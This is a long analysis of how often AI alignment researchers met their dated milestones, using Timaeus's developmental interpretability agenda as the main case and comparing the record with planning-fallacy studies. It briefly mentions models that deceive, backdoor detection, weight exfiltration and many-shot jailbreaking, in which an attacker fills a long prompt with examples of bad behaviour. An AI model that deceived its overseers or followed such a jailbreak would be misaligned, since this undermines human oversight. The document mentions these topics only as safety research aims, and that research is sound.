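Unlike ARC and Kosoy, the founders of Timaeus began with a deadline. On 12 July 2023, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues published *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a plan with a six-month first phase consisting of specific checks. Some of these researchers launched the nonprofit Timaeus that October. About seven weeks after the deadline, they announced that the approach was viable, with half of the checks unfinished. Since then, Timaeus has mostly delivered new measuring tools on time, but it has missed its targets for making AI safer.

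### What the local learning coefficient measures

Developmental biologists explain an animal's body by following its growth from the embryo. Hoogland and his colleagues wanted to explain a neural network in the same way, by finding when new structure appears during training. If most of the important structure formed in distinct steps, researchers could study one step at a time. Developers might be able to stop training when they saw something dangerous forming, such as a tendency to deceive.

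To find the steps, they used singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded and Wentworth also came to rely on. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its loss measures its errors. For a trained network, the nearby weight settings whose loss is higher by less than a small amount ε fill a volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

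Suppose a network has a single weight w, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², the good settings lie within √ε of 0, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the curve is much flatter near 0 and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range of good settings 100-fold in the first case but only tenfold in the second. A network with a low coefficient therefore works nearly as well with many different settings. Few of its weights must be exactly right, so researchers use the coefficient as a measure of complexity.

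The theory also explains why learning might happen in jumps. Given n examples, an ideal Bayesian learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest value of roughly

n × loss + λ ln n.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.09 and a λ of 20. The learner favors the simple solution until it has about 14,400 examples, then switches to the complicated one. In the theory, this switch is a phase transition.

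Real networks don't learn like this, because gradient descent changes one set of weights a little at a time. The plan nevertheless conjectured that most of the sudden changes people had seen in training were phase transitions in the theory's sense, because the same loss landscape governs both kinds of learning. Kosoy, who reviewed the post, thought the agenda was one of the most interesting in the field, but she called the relation between the two kinds of learning a key missing piece and doubted that phase transitions should be the central object of study.

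### The six-month checks

The first two checks were on networks in which other researchers had already seen abrupt changes. One was the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that has to store more features than it has room for. The other was a language model with induction heads, components that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next again. The team would then look for transitions in a wider range of models whose final structure was known. At each transition it would sort the weights into "state" variables, "control" variables and irrelevant ones. Roughly, state variables change abruptly, control variables set off the change, and the rest are irrelevant.

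| Check, due 12 January 2024 | Result by 28 February 2024 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Finish analysing the toy model of superposition | Paper in 2023; the coefficient detects the transitions | Met |
| Do the same for induction heads | Paper in early 2024 on a language model with 3 million parameters | Met, or at most seven weeks late |
| Detect transitions in models "from vision to code" | Results for linear networks and two small transformers, none for vision | Late |
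| Sort the weights at each transition | Not done, and missing from the next yearly review | Dropped |
| Interpret the network at each transition and compare with its final structure | Some analysis done, more under way | Late |
| Publish an extended update on whether the approach is viable | Published on 28 February | Late |

These marks are strict, because the grant that paid for much of the work seems to have arrived in about August 2023, and if the six months are counted from then, the main results were roughly on time. In his closing report on Manifund, the funding platform that hosted the grant, Hoogland called the project "a major success" and listed the sorting of weights as unfinished. He expected to do it in the next few months. Timaeus later developed versions of the coefficient for individual parts of a network, which answer a similar question in another way.

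The team also had a head start, because it had reported preliminary results on the toy model at a summit before publishing the plan. According to Timaeus, the toy model paper and the paper that introduced the method for estimating the coefficient were mostly or entirely complete by October. The team proposed a confidential assessment of whether the research could speed up dangerous capabilities, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone carried it out.

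### What would have counted as failure

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* names four ways the agenda could fail. Important structure might rarely form in transitions, or transitions might be so common that researchers couldn't pick out the important ones. Individual transitions might involve most of the network, so that researchers would have to reinterpret all of it each time. Or the structures might form separately, with no way to combine them into an understanding of the finished model.

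This is more than most plan posts offer, but the authors didn't give thresholds for "too rare" or "too common". In their Manifund grant proposal, they wrote that they would learn whether the approach "has legs", but also that they expected enough evidence "to confirm" that it was viable. Researchers who expect confirmation may accept weaker evidence for it.

The results only partly fit the original idea. In the small language model, the coefficient revealed stages that were not visible in the loss alone, and these stages matched changes in what the model could do, such as predicting a word from the one before it. But the changes were not necessarily fast, and Timaeus began calling them developmental stages instead of phase transitions. A sceptic could say that the team had found the gradual learning it had listed as a way to fail. Timaeus could answer that the failure it had listed was gradual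 learning without a discrete marker, and that the coefficient provided one.

Timaeus concluded that enough important structure forms in stages to make the approach worth pursuing, though it didn't claim that all structure does. That conclusion is reasonable for the models Timaeus studied, and it mainly addresses the worry that transitions would be too rare. Those models had only 50,000 or 3 million parameters, so they provide much less evidence about whether anyone could combine hundreds of stages into an account of a large model.

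### Larger models and safety

The plan gave no date for Phase 2, which was to build new tools. But the team soon gave dates for other aims, and Timaeus added several more in its review of 2024, published in February 2025.

| Aim | Given | Due | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete new techniques for alignment | July 2023 | July 2025 | Tools for studying networks by then; a paper on correcting reward-model biases in 2026 | Too vague to score |
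| Analyse GPT-2 | February 2024 | December 2024 | Had estimated the coefficient for the smallest version | Met |
| Follow-up work on "susceptibilities" | February 2025 | About April 2025 | Paper on 25 April | Met |
| Singular psychometrics | February 2025 | April 2025 | Never published | Dropped |
| Weight exfiltration | February 2025 | April 2025 | A closely related paper in October | Late |
| New techniques for finding circuits | February 2025 | December 2025 | Hoogland was presenting one by December | Met |
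| Apply the tools to models with tens of billions of parameters | February 2025 | December 2025 | No public result found | Late |
| Concrete safety improvements for frontier models | February 2025 | February 2026 | Not achieved by mid-2026 | Late |

The GPT-2 mark is generous, because estimating the coefficient is easier than explaining how the model's structure formed. To estimate it, researchers start from the trained weights, add noise while pulling the weights back towards their original values, and measure how much the loss rises. By February 2025, Timaeus had reported doing this for models with billions of parameters. Timaeus called it a remarkable empirical fact that a few hundred samples often gave consistent measurements.

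Consistent measurements can still be wrong. Timaeus had checked the method in deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theorists can calculate the right answer, which they can't yet do for an ordinary large language model. So Timaeus had removed much of the doubt about whether the calculation took too much compute, but less about what the result meant.

Susceptibilities, a further step towards detail, measure how a model responds to small changes in its training data. The paper on them, listed on the *Developmental Interpretability* website, applied them to small language models. Timaeus had promised the work for "around the same time" as two projects due by April, so it was on time.

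Those two projects were about safety, and neither was finished on time. In singular psychometrics, Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute wanted to tell whether a model had memorised a test or had the ability the test measured. Two models may get the same score in different ways, and the coefficient might show the difference. The weight exfiltration project was about how far anyone could compress a model, which affects how easily a thief could copy it out of a data centre.

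Singular psychometrics is the clearest missed estimate. In an early 2025 update to *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a 2024 grant proposal, Hoogland wrote that the project's main obstacle was gone and that it was in its final stage, on track for the end of March. In *Final update and close-out (August 2026)*, he reported that Timaeus had never published it. Other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, which made it less valuable. Some of the rest went into the October 2025 paper on compression.

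Lack of money explains what happened with psychometrics less well than it explains other parts of Timaeus's record. The 2024 proposal sought $670,000 for a set of safety projects with conference deadlines in 2025, but Timaeus received $80,680. It never attempted the project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour. It also didn't build its planned detector for hidden backdoors, although someone outside Timaeus succeeded with a closely related tool. The proposal's dates assumed full funding, so it would be unfair to score them as forecasts. But by February 2025 Timaeus had about $2.5 million for the year and had chosen psychometrics as its priority.

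The most ambitious target was to demonstrate safety improvements for frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 6 to 12 months. Timaeus merged in 2026 into Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders include Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, another author of the 2023 plan. They write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They also think singular learning theory can't solve alignment alone, because it might identify when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for.

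In a comment on the 2024 proposal, Adam Gleave, an informal adviser to Timaeus, praised how well the team worked but was wary because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain rather little. Timaeus has since shown that its theory makes correct predictions about small models, which is real progress but doesn't settle Gleave's doubt about large ones.

### Why some targets were easier to meet

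On a strict count, Timaeus did not meet its shorter targets at a higher rate than its longer ones. It met two of the nine targets with six months or less to run, or three if the induction heads paper counts, and two of the four longer ones that can be scored. The early misses were small, though, since the team had partial results and a verdict within weeks.

A target's subject seems to have mattered more than the time allowed for it. Timaeus met five of the seven targets that involved building or applying measuring tools on time or within weeks of the deadline. It met none of the three that bore directly on safety. A grouping like this is easy to find after seeing the outcomes, and thirteen targets is a small sample, but a plausible reason for it is that the team already knew how to measure its coefficient and still had to find out whether the measurement would help with safety.

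Easier targets therefore explain much of the early success. The toy-model analysis was well under way when the team promised it. To test this explanation, Timaeus would have to record how much of each project was complete when it set the target date. If it met only the dates for nearly finished work, that would be little evidence that it can predict how long new research will take.

There is less evidence that Timaeus forecast well. It gave no probabilities, and its wording was a poor guide to which targets it would meet. It said it "will complete" psychometrics and weight exfiltration by April and missed both, but it called the GPT-2 analysis, a target it met, only an "aim". Probabilities for both easy and hard targets would show whether the team could tell them apart.

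Faster feedback clearly helped the research. Small models are quick to train and examine, and within months the team had learned that the transitions it studied were often slow and revised its account of them. It is less clear that feedback improved the team's estimates, since its estimate for psychometrics was wrong even after more than a year of practice. The best test would compare experimental and theoretical projects by the same people, with similar time limits and a similar amount of work left.

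Resolution may soon be able to run a similar test. Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how a Resolution researcher used AI agents to write a machine-checkable proof of resolution of singularities, a theorem on which singular learning theory depends. The proof took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of computing. If theory is hard to schedule because feedback is slow, estimates for this kind of mathematics should now start to improve.

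## The estimates side by side, and whether anyone was calibrated

Eighteen dated estimates from the five cases now have an outcome, and on a strict count the authors met four of them. Thirteen of the eighteen come from Timaeus. On this record, the dates for individual results look too early, although the evidence is weaker than the count of four in eighteen makes it seem. The estimates for whole agendas can't be scored yet because they are all still open.

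| Author | Milestone | Stated | Due | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Abstraction algorithms ready to demonstrate | Dec 2021 | Jun 2022 | No algorithms by Dec 2022 | Late |
| Wentworth | Core concepts of agency | Dec 2021 | Dec 2024 | First core piece only | Late |
| Wentworth | Field becomes roughly paradigmatic | Dec 2021 | Dec 2026 | Hope largely given up in 2024 | Dropped |
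| Wentworth | 40% chance that the field converges on decoding networks | Dec 2022 | Dec 2024 | No convergence | Late |
| Wentworth | Workable paradigm of his own | Dec 2021 | Dec 2026 | Still exploring | Not yet due |
| Wentworth | Whole plan in about 8 years | Dec 2021 | Dec 2029 | Open | Not yet due |
| Wentworth | Better than even odds of success before AGI | Dec 2021 | 2036 | Odds cut to below 50% | Not yet due |
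| Wentworth | Emergency scheme | Dec 2021 | 24 months after he starts | Not started | Not yet due |
| Byrnes | Neuroscience journal paper | Dec 2024 | Spring 2025 | Absent from the next review | Dropped |
| ARC staff | 10–20% chance that the ambitious agenda works | By Jan 2025 | No fixed date | Open | Not yet due |
| Christiano (ARC) | 10% chance of the most ambitious goals | 2026 | Arrival of superhuman AI | Open | Not yet due |
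| Christiano (ARC) | Likely to learn of failure within 6–12 months, if ARC is going to fail | 2026 | Late 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| Timaeus | Analyse toy model of superposition | Jul 2023 | Jan 2024 | Paper in 2023 | Met |
| Timaeus | Analyse induction heads | Jul 2023 | Jan 2024 | Paper in early 2024 | Late by up to seven weeks, or met |
| Timaeus | Detect transitions in a wider range of models | Jul 2023 | Jan 2024 | Partly done | Late |
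| Timaeus | Sort weights at each transition | Jul 2023 | Jan 2024 | Not done | Dropped |
| Timaeus | Interpret networks at each transition | Jul 2023 | Jan 2024 | Partly done | Late |
| Timaeus | Update on viability | Jul 2023 | Jan 2024 | Published 28 Feb | Late |
| Timaeus | Analyse GPT-2 | Feb 2024 | Dec 2024 | Coefficient estimated | Met |
| Timaeus | Susceptibilities | Feb 2025 | Apr 2025 | Paper in April | Met |
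| Timaeus | Singular psychometrics | Feb 2025 | Apr 2025 | Never published | Dropped |
| Timaeus | Weight exfiltration | Feb 2025 | Apr 2025 | Related paper in October | Late |
| Timaeus | New techniques for finding circuits | Feb 2025 | Dec 2025 | Presented by December | Met |
| Timaeus | Tools applied to models with tens of billions of parameters | Feb 2025 | Dec 2025 | No public result found | Late |
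| Timaeus | Safety improvements for frontier models | Feb 2025 | Feb 2026 | Not achieved by mid-2026 | Late |

Another five statements sound like estimates but are too vague to score. Four are about the author's own results: Wentworth's image product, the progress that would have "thrilled" Soares, ARC's papers due "in the coming months" and Timaeus's new alignment techniques. The fifth is about other people's work. Byrnes writes in the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* that "with a lot of luck" researchers who map the brain's wiring will start, as soon as the next few years, to mass-produce the measurements he needs. Many other goals had no timing, and how many there are depends on how finely one divides them.

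MIRI's yearly scores are not in the table either, because they rate each year's progress rather than predict when a result would arrive. Kosoy gave no time estimates.

| | Met | Late | Dropped | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By horizon** | | | | |
| About six months or less | 2 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Seven to twelve months | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Longer, or no fixed date | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| **By kind** | | | | |
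| Own result | 4 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Whole agenda | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Field-wide change | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Estimates with shorter horizons did not have a better record. But all four scored estimates in the second row come from Timaeus, so they are weak evidence about researchers in general. Wentworth made both field-wide forecasts, and they concern nearly the same event.

### How strong the evidence is

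If ten estimates are calibrated medians and independent, each has a 50% chance of being missed, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of hits and misses are equally likely. Eight or more misses occur in 56 of those patterns (45 with eight, 10 with nine and 1 with ten), a chance of about 5.5%. By the same method, a calibrated forecaster would meet four or fewer of eighteen medians about 1.5% of the time.

That figure changes a good deal with small, defensible changes to the marks.

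| Which estimates count | Met | Chance of so few, if all were independent calibrated medians |
|---|---|---|
| All, marked strictly | 4 of 18 | 1.5% |
| All, with induction heads counted as met | 5 of 18 | 4.8% |
| All, with Timaeus's first six months counted from its grant | 6 of 18 | 11.9% |
| Timaeus only, marked strictly | 4 of 13 | 13.3% |
| Everyone except Timaeus | 0 of 5 | 3.1% |

The third row assumes that the grant arrived in August 2023, which gives Timaeus until the end of February, so both the induction heads paper and the update meet the deadline. Counting the six original checks as a single milestone, "finish the first phase", would give three successes in thirteen, with a probability of 4.6%.

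The estimates were not independent, either. The same small team was responsible for all six of Timaeus's first checks, so trouble with one was likely to delay the others. The eighteen estimates come from only six occasions, and on five of those, most or all of the estimates missed. If all the estimates from one occasion succeeded or failed together, the evidence would be equivalent to six coin tosses, which produce five or more misses about 11% of the time. Real estimates are not linked that closely, so the true figure is probably between 1.5% and 11% on the strict marks.

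A larger problem is that only one of the eighteen estimates, Wentworth's 40%, came with a probability, so we don't know how confident the other researchers were. If they all thought they had a 30% chance of meeting each date, a set of calibrated, independent estimates would do this badly about a third of the time. If they meant 70%, it would happen about once in 25,000 times. Whether the outcomes suggest poor calibration therefore depends on how one reads words such as "aim" and "will".

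The surrounding text sometimes helps show whether a date is a forecast or a hope. Just before Wentworth says in *The Plan* that he "expects/hopes" to have efficient abstraction algorithms by mid-2022, he says that if he learned AGI was two years away, he would probably spend "a few more months" making the algorithms as efficient as he could, then apply them to neural networks. He doesn't mention hope there, and he writes as if most of the remaining work was optimisation, so it seems fair to treat his date as at least a median.

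Which estimates to include is also a matter of judgement. MIRI published ten of its yearly forecasts early in the year they covered, and it reached or beat seven of them. Including these ten raises the share of estimates met from 22% to 39%. But MIRI graded itself, and a result equal to the forecast counts as a success, so those seven successes were easier to achieve than seven dated papers would have been.

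### Which estimates never reach the table

Researchers who give up tend to stop writing plans, so their misses go unrecorded. MIRI stopped publishing forecasts after its worst year, and Byrnes skipped his review of 2023. Researchers who succeed may also stop writing plans, which would bias the record in the opposite direction, but none of the five agendas has been completed.

Yearly public plans are also unusual. One reader of the 2023 edition of *The Plan* wished that everyone doing important work would publish something similar. People who publish such plans may be more candid than their colleagues, or more confident, and it is hard to say which matters more.

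Authors also choose which milestones to give dates for. Someone who expects to be late can describe the goal without a date, so the dated estimates are probably the ones their authors felt surest about. Timaeus dated a toy-model analysis that was already well under way, while MIRI gave no dates for its large and uncertain 2017 programme. The published estimates therefore make researchers look better at forecasting than their private expectations would.

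The record also leaves out finished work that was never listed in a plan, which makes it look worse. According to the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, several people told Byrnes that year that they wanted to cite his introductory series but were unable or unwilling to put blog posts in a bibliography, so he had it converted into a 200-page PDF and posted it on a preprint server. He hadn't listed this in his plan for the year, so it can't count as an estimate met. The strict record would need ten such successes, and no unrecorded misses, to reach half.

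The count is also biased against long estimates. A forecast for 2029 can enter it today only if the author has reached the goal early or abandoned it, and abandoning it is probably more common. That is why the table lists Wentworth's five-year forecast for the field as a failure two years before its deadline. Without it, four of the remaining seventeen estimates succeeded, so the success rate changes little.

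On balance, these effects probably make researchers' estimates look more accurate than they were. The successes that go unannounced tend to be small, like the PDF, whereas the undated work includes MIRI's largest programme, on which MIRI admitted making less progress than expected. But this judgement rests on a handful of examples, and nobody can count the plans that researchers never published.

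### How outsiders have judged the plans

Several outsiders have assessed these agendas, mostly for how promising they are. *Review of AI Alignment Progress* (2023), a commentator's blog post, listed Wentworth's 2022 update among its promising ideas and reported more signs of decent progress in interpretability than expected. It appeared two months after Wentworth gave his 40% forecast for the field. Wentworth was evidently not alone in thinking interpretability was going well, which is another reason to doubt that different people's errors are independent.

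*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) covers far more agendas, but its compilers spent only about an hour on each entry, used public information and were not specialists in most of the work. An hour is enough to help newcomers and funders find out what is going on, which was the compilers' aim, but hardly enough to trace one researcher's promises through several years of posts.

LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, has readers vote on older posts. It announced the votes on posts from 2021 in February 2023, seven months after Wentworth's date for the algorithms had passed. In a review below *The Plan*, one reader gave the post +9 for asking clear questions and making readers feel they could pursue the same plan, but didn't mention the missed date. The forum also displays forecasts of which posts will make the year's top fifty. One of Wentworth's later updates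 had a 14% chance, but that is a forecast about the post's popularity, not his research.

A review of Byrnes's work comes closer to a forecast. The reviewer, apparently Kosoy, doubts that Byrnes will find an explicit version of human drives that developers could write into an AI. Even if he doesn't, she thinks the research could keep theories of agents broad enough to include people and supply facts about people that an alignment method might need, such as roughly how much computing the brain does. She gives no date or probability, so her prediction can't be scored either.

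### Who was calibrated

MIRI has the best-supported claim to being calibrated. It is the only one of the five that wrote down numerical expectations year after year and compared them with results, and its expected and actual scores add up to the same total. The strongest objection is that the totals could match even if the individual forecasts were poorly calibrated. If they were well calibrated, the areas where MIRI expected a 3 should have averaged about 3, and those where it expected a 1 should have averaged about 1.

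| Expected score | Number of forecasts | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

MIRI did equally well, on average, where it expected modest progress and where it expected almost none. The scale partly explains this, because no result can score below 1, so a forecast of 1 can be too low but never too high. But that doesn't explain why the forecasts of 3 fell short. The single forecast of 5 doesn't show that MIRI could predict progress, because MIRI published it when the result was nearly ready. In the ten forecasts MIRI published early in the year, the areas where it expected a 1 averaged 2.3, and those where it expected a 3 averaged 2.0. MIRI was not too optimistic overall in these ten forecasts, but it couldn't tell which of its research areas would do well.

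Timaeus could be calibrated if its dates were medians. It met four of thirteen on the strict marks, or six if the first phase starts with the grant, which is close to the half one would expect from medians. But a team that says it "will complete" a project by April usually means there is more than an even chance, and on that reading Timaeus was overconfident. It is the only author here with enough dated outcomes to have settled the question, had it stated probabilities.

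We can judge Byrnes's calibration by only one outcome, a paper he said he would "probably" write. If "probably" means 70%, he should miss three times in ten, so one miss doesn't show whether he was calibrated. He doesn't seem eager to give numbers. In a footnote to his 2025 review, where other researchers might state a probability of catastrophe, he describes a film three-quarters over, in which the hero has lost all his powers and the audience can't see how the scriptwriters will save him.

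ARC's researchers give probabilities, but a single outcome will barely test them. If one forecaster gives the agenda a 10% chance of success and another gives it 20%, they have assigned failure probabilities of 90% and 80%, so failure would hardly distinguish them. Success would favour the second forecaster by only two to one. Kosoy gives nothing that can be judged for calibration.

Wentworth was probably overconfident about individual results. He missed all four of his scored estimates, although he gave one of them less than even odds. His odds for the whole plan are harder to fault. The failure to produce algorithms in 2022 doesn't refute them, because he says in *The Plan* that they also rest on many variations of the two routes he describes and on some entirely different routes.

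In the same post, he used past errors to correct a different forecast. His inside view still allowed for another AI winter, a period of little progress or funding, but he gave this less weight because the same reasoning had led to poor predictions about the previous few years. In 2021, he had no similar record of estimates for his own research to learn from.

His next estimate comes due in December 2026, when he expected to have at least a workable paradigm. If he doesn't have one, he will have missed all five estimates. A calibrated forecaster would miss all five about 4% of the time if the estimates were independent.

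## How far the ordinary planning fallacy explains the record

On the strict count, alignment researchers met four of their eighteen dated estimates, or 22%. Students who predicted when they would finish ordinary coursework and chores met between 29% and 44% of theirs. The planning fallacy can therefore explain most of the missed dates without assuming that alignment is especially difficult. It explains less well why theoretical work sometimes progressed faster than expected, or why MIRI's researchers were right on average but couldn't predict which areas would do well.

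### How large the ordinary effect is

Kahneman and Tversky had little direct evidence for the planning fallacy when they described it in their 1977 report, which became a 1979 paper. They cited a study of engineers who underestimated how long power-station repairs would take, and added that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. Kahneman's memorable textbook project is only one case.

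In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross found hardly any earlier research and ran five studies. In the first, they telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, and the dates they would expect if everything went as well or as badly as possible.

| Prediction | Average predicted | Average actual | Students who finished by then |
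|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 55.5 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 55.5 days | 48.7% |

The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true overrun was larger. About half the students met their worst-case date, so that date was roughly a median estimate. Their predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did (correlation 0.77).

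In the second study, students named tasks that they intended to finish within a week. Their coursework took an average of 10.7 days instead of the 5.8 they had predicted. They finished only 37% of it on time, although they had been 74% sure of their dates on average. The alignment record doesn't show how confident researchers were in the dates they wrote down. If they resembled these students, they thought each date would probably hold, rather than intending it as a median, and they were clearly overconfident.

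Alignment researchers may be somewhat worse at planning than ordinary planners such as the thesis students, but eighteen estimates are too few to show it. If the outcomes were independent, people who meet 30% of their dates, as the students did, would meet four or fewer out of eighteen about a third of the time. At 44%, the best rate in the students' unprompted predictions, this would happen about 5% of the time.

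Where the delays have a measurable length, they are of ordinary size too.

| Work | Expected | Took | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' one-hour computer assignment | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.2 |
| Timaeus's update on viability | 6 months | 7.5 months | 1.3 |
| Honours theses | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 |
| Students' coursework | 5.8 days | 10.7 days | 1.8 |
| Timaeus's work on weight exfiltration | About 2 months | About 8 months | About 4 |
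| Kahneman's textbook | About 2 years | 8 years | 4 |
| Wentworth's core concepts | 3 years | Unfinished after 4 years | Over 1.3 |
| Wentworth's abstraction algorithms | 6 months | Unfinished after a year | Over 2 |

The last two ratios are only lower limits, and they could still grow well beyond the ordinary range.

Researchers disagree about whether people usually underestimate how long work takes. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's *From Origami to Software Development* (2012) reviewed studies from several fields and found that underestimates outnumbered overestimates in engineering and management, but not in psychology. Their later book, *Time Predictions* (2018), put the typical error at 20–30% and found no general tendency in either direction. Larger projects were an exception, with a median overrun of about 20% for software projects of at least 100 working hours. Errors were also large mainly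 where people had little experience with the kind of task, and alignment researchers have little experience with most of their milestones.

Part of the disagreement is about what people are predicting. *Backward planning*, a study of whether planning backwards from the end of a task helps, cites many experiments in which people finished later than they expected. Those experiments concern completion dates, whereas much of the engineering research concerns hours of work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen complain that many studies don't distinguish between the two. The computer assignment in the table took about an hour, so students who finished it a day late had misjudged when they would do it, not how long it would take. Plan posts give dates, so the people writing them can make both mistakes.

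### Four explanations, tried on the plan posts

To explain the planning fallacy, Buehler and colleagues emphasise that people imagine the work going smoothly. They recorded students thinking aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Of the thoughts in 67 usable recordings, 71% were about plans for doing the work, 3% about problems that might come up and 1% about past problems.

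If researchers write their yearly plans this way, we would expect them to describe the steps, leave out the obstacles, and lose time to things missing from the plan. The conferences and training that took up much of Wentworth's 2022 fit this pattern well. Kahneman's team likewise lost time to illnesses, divorces and bureaucracy.

Most plan posts do discuss obstacles. Timaeus's founders named four ways their agenda could fail, and Byrnes saw a decent chance of roadblocks. But the posts often don't connect these obstacles to the date. When Hoogland reported in early 2025 that the main obstacle to the psychometrics project was gone, he gave a date that left almost no time for others. *The Plan − 2023 Version* begins with what Wentworth calls a "median happy trajectory", apparently a typical route among those that end well. He attached no date to it, but a date based on such a route would leave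 out all the routes that fail.

A smooth scenario also leaves out good surprises, which may be why theory can progress faster than expected in a year when a dated milestone is late. A single unsolved step can delay a specific milestone, such as Wentworth's algorithms, while any good result counts towards general progress. The planning fallacy explains why the algorithms were late, but not why Wentworth expected too little of the theory or why MIRI had good surprises on Vingean reflection.

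People may also know about their past delays and discount them. Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain one occasion when they had finished a task late and one when a friend had. The students attributed their own lateness to causes that were more temporary (4.7 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and more specific to that task. But the students chose which occasions to describe and may have picked unusual ones, which could explain the difference without any discounting.

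A fourth study tested whether reminding students of their past work makes their predictions more accurate. Before predicting when they would finish the computer assignment, some students described how they had done on similar work. They said they usually finished about a day before the deadline. They then predicted they would need 5.3 days, and took 6.3. The optimism disappeared only among students who also worked out the date that their own history implied and wrote a plausible story of how they might finish on that date.

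This result is a problem for yearly reviews, because an author who lists last year's delays has done roughly what the first group did, and may still ignore them when setting the next date. Wentworth did this in December 2021, when he gave himself another six months after six slow ones. At MIRI, Soares lowered his forecast for error tolerance only after a second bad year. But he also didn't raise his forecast for Vingean reflection after a good year, so he seems to have treated that year as a fluke, as he had the first bad one. If he had merely been protecting his optimism, he would have raised that forecast.

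Another possibility is that people misremember how long earlier work took. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate those shorter than two minutes and underestimate the longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. A planner who remembers long tasks as shorter than they were will expect the next one to be short. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suspect that the contrast between small and large tasks is partly a statistical artefact of random error.

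Misremembering probably explains little of the alignment record, because researchers can look up the dates of their own posts. Byrnes, for example, said his work on social instincts took about five years, which matches the time from 2019 to 2024. People also overestimate how long short tasks take, but that shouldn't lead to early finishes here, because all the projects in these plans are large. Even a two-month milestone takes a full-time researcher more than 300 hours.

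The remaining explanation is that planners give early dates to win money or approval. Buehler and colleagues accept that promoters of large construction projects may do so deliberately. In their second study, they tested a milder version of this explanation by telling some students that researchers would check their predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the others. However, a comment on LessWrong's *Planning Fallacy* quotes Wikipedia's summary of an experiment in which people who made their predictions anonymously showed no optimism. That evidence is third-hand, but it suggests that who will see a prediction can affect how optimistic it is.

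If researchers gave optimistic dates mainly to win approval, they would be more optimistic in public than in private. But Wentworth's private estimate of eight years was more optimistic than the odds he published. ARC's researchers openly say that their most ambitious goals will probably fail, which is unlikely to win over funders. Timaeus is the most likely exception, since some of its dates come from grant proposals. Yet it gave its worst date, for psychometrics, when it already had money for the year. It may have wanted to impress future funders, but planning for a smooth scenario explains the miss just as well.

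### Whether a correction helped

In *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), Wentworth recalls correcting for the planning fallacy, and none of the other authors say they did. We can't yet tell whether his corrections were large enough, because the estimates he corrected have no outcome yet and he apparently made no such correction to the two dates he missed for his own results.

In the experiments, correcting for optimism did not reduce the average size of the error. Of the students who had to connect their history to the new assignment, 60% finished on time, against 29% of students who got no reminder. But their predictions were off by an average of 1.9 days, against 1.8 for the students without a reminder, and they were too pessimistic about as often as they were too optimistic. The thesis students' worst-case dates were off by an average of 23.2 days, in either direction, and their best estimates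 by 22.6.

A researcher who adds a margin to every date may therefore become calibrated without getting any better at telling which milestones will be late. MIRI's yearly scores are consistent with this. They were right on average, but the correlation between expected and actual scores was only 0.30, and it falls to 0.04 without the one result that was nearly ready when MIRI published its forecast. In the students' unprompted predictions, the correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.81. MIRI rated progress on a five-point scale and the students counted days, so the comparison is rough. Still, MIRI's record reverses the usual pattern, in which people are too optimistic but know which tasks will take longest.

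Another common remedy is to ask someone else for the estimate. In the fifth study, students predicted that another student would take 8.5 days on average to finish the computer assignment. The students doing the work had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers thought much more about what might go wrong, but they overshot and were no more accurate. They also didn't know the person and had little experience to draw on. The LessWrong essay *Planning Fallacy* claims that experienced outsiders are often much more accurate than the planners. None of the outsiders who judged the alignment agendas gave a date, so the record can't show whether that holds here.

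### Doctoral research as a comparison

Assignments and software projects are poor comparisons for research that may have no answer, but doctorates are closer. Most Dutch doctoral candidates have a contract of three to five years with a fixed end date, so *What Took Them So Long?* (Van de Schoot, Yerkes and colleagues, 2013) could define delay as the actual duration minus the planned one, instead of just counting how many years a degree took.

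Alignment researchers dropped four of their eighteen dated milestones, or 22%. That is not unusually high compared with the roughly 25% of doctoral candidates in the Netherlands who never finish, or the 40% of curriculum teams known to Kahneman's expert that gave up. But a milestone is a much smaller commitment than a doctorate, and four is a very small number of cases.

The Dutch data have two weaknesses as a test of the planning fallacy. Candidates have no say in the length of their contract, so a late thesis doesn't show that its author expected to finish sooner. The survey of delays also covered only people who had already registered to defend their thesis, so it left out everyone who gave up.

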